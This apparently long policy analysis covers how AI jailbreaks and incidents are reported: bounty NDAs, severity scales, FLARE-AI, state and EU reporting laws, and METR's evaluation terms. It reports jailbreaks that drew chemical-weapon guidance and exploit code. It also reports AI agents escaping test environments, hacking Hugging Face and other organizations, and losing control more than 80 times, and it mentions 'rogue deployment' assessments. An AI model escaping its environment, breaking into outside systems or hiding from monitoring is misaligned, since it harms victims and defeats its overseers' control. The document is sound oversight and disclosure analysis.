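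Barton-Cooper and Gleave exaggerate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use for biological jailbreaks, and the company has also invited other kinds of reports by email. However, its two security policies give different email addresses, so a newcomer could miss the right one. A developer may also not reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

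*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, government agencies, AI incident databases and others. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. OpenAI's public form for harmful content was the only one with neither public disclosure nor coordination. These counts describe what each system provides for on paper, and the researchers found little evidence that developers actually publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors.

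Anthropic handles ordinary software bugs more openly. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to send separate reports to every AI company a flaw affects. But researchers must wait for Anthropic's written notice before publishing, and the policy sets no deadline for it. This is weaker than the 30 or 45 days Anthropic aims to give other organizations before publishing flaws its models find in their software. If Anthropic thinks a volunteer maintainer can manage with 30 days, it should be able to accept a deadline itself.

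### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's stated reason for the NDA in its biology bounty is to protect "Program confidentiality", which restates the rule without justifying it. There are better reasons to withhold the questions, the answers and the jailbreak. The harmful biology questions participants receive, and any detailed answers they obtain, could help someone build a weapon, and a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. But these reasons don't explain why a participant may never tell the public that a safeguard failed and how long the repair took.

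Hacking is a less clear-cut case because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a software vulnerability and discloses it responsibly. This argument is about software bugs, not jailbreaks, but it suggests why Anthropic might worry less about a jailbreak that gets Claude to find bugs than about one that gets it to explain a pathogen.

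Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer another explanation, that Anthropic was under more pressure over hacking. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model because of a reported jailbreak, barring foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. On June 30, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had lifted the controls, and launched the cyber channel in the same post.

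The timing supports them, and Anthropic has not said why the rules for the two channels differ so much. Concern about dangerous details could also have led to a narrower biology NDA that let researchers describe a flaw in general terms once it was fixed. Anthropic runs its cyber channel without an NDA and still asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers to collect reports through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried Google's alternatives. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or complain that it is unlawful, but neither route lets the user describe the jailbreak or guarantees a response.

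Google may be right that many fixes are slow, and that would be a good reason not to promise a repair within 90 days. But a team doing long-term work would presumably still want a detailed report, so slow fixes are a poor reason to refuse one.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from responding. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. By the same reasoning, a company would be legally safer if it never acknowledged a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this could explain why some researchers get no reply, though they have no direct evidence that it does in any particular case. Understaffing could also leave reports unanswered, and outside researchers would be unable to tell which was the cause.

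### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

The severity grade given to a jailbreak affects how fast a company fixes it, what the company pays the finder and whether a government intervenes. The company has an interest in a low grade, since it may have advertised how well its model withstands attacks.

The government and Anthropic differed widely on the severity of the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 export controls. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government considered this serious enough to restrict a major product within days of its launch. Anthropic reported that many of the older, weaker models it tested found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its small model Haiku 4.5.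 Anthropic's view was that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

Katie Moussouris, the bounty specialist, read the report at Anthropic's request. According to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes, she said it showed "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her. Her view and the comparison with weaker models make Anthropic's account fairly convincing. But Anthropic ran the comparison, chose her as a reader, and wanted to get its product back on the market. An independent grader could have settled the matter with more authority, and perhaps before the shutdown.

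Anthropic then published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
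- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, its overall grade is 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

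Under the fourth point, a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets none. A finder can therefore raise a flaw's official severity by publishing it, or help keep it low by signing an NDA. This is reasonable if the grade only guides how urgently the company should act. It would be misleading in a public comparison of safeguards, because two equally bad failures could receive different grades depending on who had kept quiet.

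Graders may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. This prevents a company from overruling an inconvenient result at the last step, but the company could still score the four points too low to begin with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each such case in published statistics. Both also want similar scales for other dangers, since the draft covers only hacking. Outsiders still can't see Anthropic's rubric for biology, where a mistaken grade could do the most harm.

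### FLARE-AI and the Frontier Model Forum

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models may have to fill out a different form for each company. Some of the people behind the 2024 and 2025 proposals built FLARE-AI to replace those forms with one. It opened as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, after its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

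Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise they fill in up to about 30 fields, six of which are required. The tool turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. Reporters can change that list, or download the file without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI keeps no central archive of reports that someone could suppress or steal.

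Researchers can report a flaw to CERT/CC, the coordinator for software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the report enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software. CERT/CC's experts review the report with the university's AI security incident team. If they think it warrants action, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also assign the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and publish a note about it. This would give the finding a public record that the model's developer doesn't control.

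It is too early to tell whether FLARE-AI works. Its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly when the tool opened. The university's announcement also does not mention a deadline for publishing AI flaws. Without one, a developer could treat a report sent through FLARE-AI just as it would have treated an email.

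The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also brokered an agreement that lets member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, privately share information about jailbreaks and defenses. A company that learns of a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model can warn the rival without telling anyone else. This could protect users faster than any public process, and competitors are more likely to exchange sensitive details if they know no one else will see them.

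But outsiders don't know how often companies use the agreement. Someone who reports a flaw to one member can't check whether the others heard about it, and developers outside the forum may hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to publish how much they share. A yearly count of jailbreaks exchanged, with the typical time to a fix, would show whether the agreement works as a warning system and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

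### Where the software comparison fails

Jailbreaks only partly fit the software pattern of report, patch and publication. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to them is probably impossible, and says software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a stricter fix would have made the product worse for honest users.

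If a fix is a matter of degree, a rule that allows publication only "after a fix" could let a company delay publication for years by saying that it is still improving its filters. Project Zero had a milder form of this problem with software and ended it by making the publication date independent of the patch. The same solution would suit jailbreaks if the finder publishes only a general account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend NDAs that permanently cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. The NDAs should also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

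Jailbreaks that transfer between models make it harder to decide when to publish. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models and each company has a 90 percent chance of blocking it within 90 days. If their delays are independent, the chance that all four are ready is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so publishing the full method on day 90 would expose at least one of them in about a third of cases. If the finder has told only one company, the other three have had no time to prepare. This is a strong argument for notifying all the affected companies at once. NDAs that prevent the finder from warning other companies are therefore hard to defend on safety grounds.

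As with software bugs, the case for long secrecy depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them (their article doesn't specify which) found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using simple, public techniques. On June 30, Anthropic said nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. Keeping a jailbreak secret may help for some time if the model is so well defended that jailbreaks are rare, but anyone using the same public techniques could probably find another in a weaker model within a week.

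In the example of the chatbot that explains chemical weapons, the outside researcher's options depend on which company made it. If OpenAI made it, he could apply to its weapons bounty, but he would need the company's consent to publish anything he submitted. If Anthropic made it, neither the biology bounty nor the biology form would cover a chemical weapon, so he would have to report it by email. In either case he could also use FLARE-AI to prepare a report for CERT/CC and other developers. No general rule sets how long he must then wait, though waiting 90 days would follow the 2024 proposal. He keeps the right to announce the failure, leaving out the wording that caused it, only if he forgoes the bounty.

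A researcher's position is different if the chatbot is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers liked testing Meta's Llama models partly because no company could close their accounts for it. The developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies will still have the flaw. An embargo still gives companies that host the model time to add a filter, and other developers time to check their own models. The wording of the prompt that exposes the flaw should stay private for as long as it works on the old copies, which may be forever, but businesses that still use the old version need to know it is unsafe so that they can replace it.

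## Legal reporting duties and late disclosures, 2025 to 2026

Only a law can oblige an AI developer to report incidents. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules that require makers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to a government office, but only the Californian and European rules were in force in November 2026. By then, AI agents from several companies had broken into other organizations' computers, and the public had learned of the break-ins from a victim, journalists, a lawsuit and the companies themselves.

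### What each regime requires

Before these laws, developers decided for themselves how to handle and report safety incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared their practices. OpenAI described formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, but the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects whistleblowers and gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A large developer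 that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

New York and Illinois copied much of California's law but shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the change a marked departure. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

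The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm.

| Regime and status | Who is covered | What they must do | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
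|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Yearly anonymized totals from 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice: duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Makers of models with systemic risk; the Code's deadlines bind those that signed it | Report serious incidents | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No incident reports; summaries of safety documents in some cases |
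| New York, RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports on AI safety from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315: from January 2027 | Frontier developers; audits for large ones | Report critical safety incidents; undergo a yearly independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Redacted audit reports |
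| White House accord: signed September 29, 2026, voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Maintain internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None reported | None reported | No publication duty reported |

California's law also requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. The developer writes this explanation itself, but must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the published text.

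Illinois goes further by requiring independent safety audits of frontier models, the first state law to do so according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors assess each year whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and record-keeping among the bill's provisions. An auditor who can read the company's internal incident log can check whether the official reports omit anything reportable. But a yearly audit will rarely speed up any single disclosure, and the auditor need not object if the company stays silent about incidents the law does not cover.

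California passed two AI audit laws in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one creates a framework for audits and the other creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence.

The White House accord is much weaker because no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that hid an incident would break no law unless another rule applied. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the companies' late-September meeting with Trump as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

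### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

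The first three need actual harm. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, and it leaves out tests designed to provoke deception.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold. The decision is understandable given the law's wording. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that the break-in fits the fourth category, because the agents escaped from a test meant to provoke hacking, not deception. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, when they may only have gone unnoticed, and that this deception had increased catastrophic risk.

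SB 53 was the narrower successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both, thinks Newsom should have signed the first. New York's law sets a faster deadline but applies it to the same short list of incidents, because its definition, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, is nearly word for word California's.

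The chatbot that explains chemical weapons would not be reportable either, because there is no critical safety incident until someone uses its answers to hurt people.

### The incidents of 2026 by date

The table shows when each incident happened and when people learned of it. "Unknown" means that the company statements and press accounts used for the table give no date.

| Incident | Event | Developer discovers it | Notice to victim or government | Publication | Who spoke first |
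|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 | Unknown; Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | The victim |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By November 16 | Unknown |
| OpenAI: external chatbot | September 20 | September 20 | Unknown | By September 25 | OpenAI |
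| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By November 16 | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The press; Google then confirmed it |

The Hugging Face case is the best documented. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and announced the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, seven days after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) dates OpenAI's first statement to July 21, one day after that finding. OpenAI published its detailed account on August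 26, 36 days after its first statement.

Most of OpenAI's delay therefore came before it noticed the incident. California alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out, CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor the agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

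Anthropic's delay may have been longer. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins on July 30 and that the faulty tests behind them went back to April. If the first break-in happened that month, between 91 and 120 days passed before the disclosure. How long Anthropic knew about the problem is more important, but unknown. It disclosed nine days after OpenAI, so the Hugging Face case plausibly prompted it to review its own records. If so, it may have published quite soon after finding the problem.

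By September OpenAI was disclosing incidents faster. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (Reuters, quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*). Four days later an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI disclosed the incident within five days.

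### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that the company had told investigators it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public. No court has tested the claim, but if both figures are right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the incidents two months after promising to lean towards transparency.

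IBTimes UK points out that 80 losses of control are not the same as 80 successful attacks. In some cases, an agent may only have reached a website it should not have reached, without harming anyone. OpenAI may have counted more broadly for the state than for the public. Bonta's office also uses the phrase "at least 80 cyber incidents", which sounds worse, but plaintiffs and defendants both have reasons to choose wording that helps their case.

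California complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relies on CyberScoop for the complaint's wording. OpenAI replies that it has worked constructively with the state, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. Because the dates are missing, OpenAI has not shown that it notified them promptly. It could settle the matter by listing the incidents with a date and a brief explanation for each.

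The suit rests on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both older and more general than SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation proved. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, though it could count differently. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company than the money.

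### Which delays a law would have shortened

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, 2026, and went public the next day. If every regime in the first table had been in force and had covered the break-in, New York and Illinois would have required a report by July 23, the European Code by July 25 and California by August 4. None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose sooner. At most, the laws would have given officials a formal report.

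All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which gives companies an incentive not to look. A developer whose monitoring catches an escape the same day must tell New York within three days. A developer that checks its logs every two months might find the same kind of escape on day 60 and report it on day 63. It would also have met the deadline, even though the victim would have gone uninformed for two months.

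In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to address part of this problem by having SB 53 require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face case. It might not cover an agent that damaged only OpenAI's own systems or one that only sent questions to an outside chatbot, though both would also be warning signs. Engadget calls the request a reversal, but Diario TI sees only a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom about state rules did not mention SB 53 by name.

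For Anthropic, the effect of a 72-hour reporting rule depends on when staff discovered the break-in, and that date is missing. If they knew about it in April, a rule that covered it would have required the company to notify officials about three months earlier. If they found it in late July, the rule would have changed almost nothing. The Australian, Meta and Google cases can't be assessed without dates. A reporting form that required both the date of the event and the date of discovery would easily fix this. California's form requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. New York's requires the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

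Widening the definition of a reportable incident would have the largest effect. More than 50 of OpenAI's incidents were apparently unpublished in November 2026. If a law had required a short report for every loss of control that reached an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt, the state could have learned the number of incidents without a subpoena.

### Reports that stop at a government office

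A developer can report an incident promptly without the public learning of it. Suppose a developer discovers on January 10, 2027 that its model has caused a critical safety incident, and reports it to California on January 25. The report is exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist who requests it will not get it. The state office that receives it must review it and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must also publish a yearly summary starting in January 2027. If the first summary has already come out, the incident will probably appear in the next one, about a year later, as part of a total that doesn't name the company.

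The legislature's reason is that incident reports may contain information that could endanger the public or compromise the response. This is a fair reason to withhold a description of a weakness the developer has not repaired, but it doesn't explain why the company's name should stay secret after the repair.

New York will publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki that mirrors a Wikipedia article. Members of the public can also send incident reports to the California and New York offices. California's office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so it could read a developer's account of an incident and leave a victim's unread.

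Officials can have their own reasons to keep quiet. A state that wants AI companies to stay and pay taxes may not want to embarrass them. An agency whose website the agents entered may not want to reveal how weak its security was. A government that uses frontier models for defense or intelligence may prefer to keep a flaw secret, and the NSA faces the same conflict when it finds a software bug. SB 53 leaves room for some of this secrecy. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

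The federal government has also kept its procedure for reviewing frontier models secret. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary review framework that gives the government early access to the models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to President Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer who finds a danger is required or allowed to warn the public.

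Under California's approach, which its designers call "trust but verify," companies report and the state checks their reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contained no systematic way to check compliance, leaving the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case supports this objection. The state got its figure of more than 80 from its own investigation, and the public learned it because the state sued. If the two sides had settled quietly, the number might still be confidential.

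Few people have the expertise to check companies' reports, and they move between employers. By the time the Carnegie guide appeared, one contributor had joined the California office that receives the reports, another had joined Anthropic and a third had joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to give the office firm rules on what it must publish, though they don't show bias. Less would then depend on the judgment of people who may have worked with the company they are checking or may hope to join it.

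### What developers object to

A developer can reasonably object that a 72-hour deadline produces premature reports. In July OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. In August it attributed most of the responsibility to an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Such details take weeks to establish, and a wrong first report about whose systems were affected could cause a panic or a lawsuit. California lets developers amend their reports, which solves the problem for reports to officials, but a public statement is harder to retract. It would make sense to require a brief confidential notice within three days and a public account later, on a date fixed in advance.

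Duplication is a weaker objection. OpenAI's 2025 letter asked California to align its rules with federal and international ones and warned of the costs of a patchwork. From January 2027, a company might have to report one serious incident to five recipients: the emergency offices of California and Illinois, the Illinois attorney general, New York's new office and the EU AI Office. But New York's form requires the same four items as California's, so much of the extra work is copying. OpenAI has since endorsed the Illinois law, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. Sending a report to several recipients also makes it harder for any one of them to suppress it.

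SB 53 includes a way for developers to avoid duplicate reporting, but it could increase secrecy. California's emergency services office may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't require anyone to inform California. If the federal government then kept the reports confidential, the state would have reduced paperwork by giving up its own access to information about the incidents.

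Security is the strongest objection to disclosure, because a report that explains how an agent got into a system may help someone else do it again. But the date, the organization affected and the type of harm seldom reveal the method, and a victim can judge for itself when publication is safe, as Hugging Face did within three days.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found. NPR notes that the suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. The suit alleges that OpenAI said too little, so the fair reading is that becoming candid partway through did not protect it, but cautious lawyers at other companies will still remember that OpenAI was sued. A reporting duty that applied equally to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage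 of disclosing, since a company could no longer avoid attention by keeping quiet.

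## Evaluators admitted by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

California could subpoena OpenAI for information, but an outside evaluator usually gets access by invitation, on terms the developer sets. Those terms determine how much of what the evaluator learns can become public. METR has published many of the terms it has worked under, and they changed considerably between 2023 and November 2026, though not always toward more openness.

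### Company approval, 2023 to 2025

METR started as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and announced its independence in December 2023. Its earliest listed assessment, of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, dates from March 2023. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators have mostly tested models before release, over an internet connection. They could see how a model answered, but not how the company used or monitored it internally.

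Companies also had final approval over some of the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. Companies had approved every report published under those arrangements, so readers cannot tell from the published reports whether a company ever refused one or approved it only after changes.

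METR's list of risk assessments, which ran to September 22, 2026, had 22 entries, and METR marked 19 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can run such a model on its own computers and publish whatever it finds without the developer's permission. It needs the company's consent to see a closed model before release or to see internal records.

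### Reviews based on unredacted drafts

In 2025 Anthropic tried a different arrangement: it wrote the risk report itself and METR reviewed it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

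An evaluator can write a redaction statement only if they have the right to read both the full and redacted versions and to say that a cut was important, even if the company would prefer they didn't.

The method has a gap, because a redaction statement alone would not alert readers to sensitive evidence that a company never put into its report. This became visible when METR reviewed Anthropic's next general risk report, from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked for comment. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarized, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

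### METR's criticism of Anthropic in May 2026

The same review is good evidence that an invited evaluator can publish criticism. Anthropic had argued in its report that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. On May 8, 2026, METR published its judgment that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR objected mainly to the staff survey. It thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The wider argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

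METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But by May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any key field.

Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR wrote an updated review of the expected changes. METR kept the original review public, recommended it to readers over the updated one, and listed the differences in an appendix. If METR had published only the updated review, Anthropic could have repaired its argument and left readers thinking the argument had been sound from the start.

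Three months after this criticism, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But the criticism was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because METR had faulted the reasoning while endorsing the conclusion. A finding that a model already on sale was dangerous would be a much harder test of the relationship.

### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR tried this between February 16 and March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

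Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

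None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, for notice only, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. This was an improvement on the earlier rule because a company could not block a report whose conclusion it disliked.

A company could, however, withdraw without the public finding out. METR called this a silent exit, and allowed it for any reason until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies enter such a review, and the two with serious problems leave after reading their private reports. The public sees four companies with no serious problems, although two of the original six had them. Readers of the Frontier Risk Report know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others started. Medicine had the same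 problem with failed trials before trials were registered. The same remedy would work here, because a company could not leave silently if METR announced the participants at the start.

METR was open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Dropping a claim one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is more troubling, because a customer or regulator would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards, and a company has less reason to improve if its results are visible only as part of an industry average.

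According to the report's redaction statement, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR explained that it flagged a cut only if it considered the material highly relevant, and that some interesting supporting details had been cut without a note. A redaction statement that flags no cuts therefore means that the evaluator thinks its conclusions still hold, though the cuts may have been large.

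### Two assessments inside OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first at Anthropic in March 2026. In the second, METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They published the investigation in August.

According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI limited that investigation to the agents' behavior during the incident and a narrow range of the company's internal activity. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

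The original plan allowed two days on site. After seeing early versions of the report, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that the evaluators could clear up questions and address the limitations they had described. Showing a company a draft lets it try to soften the text, but here it also got the evaluators more evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Even if a company removes most of the findings, readers can still learn from that description what the evaluators were allowed to examine, and judge how much weight to give a reassuring conclusion.

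In October METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI. METR's *Updates* records that one employee from each spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR published an account on October 22. This time METR could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. When an evaluator lacks that right, readers cannot tell from its silence whether material is missing. The October terms were in this respect worse than those of May and August, even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators employee-like access in the meantime.

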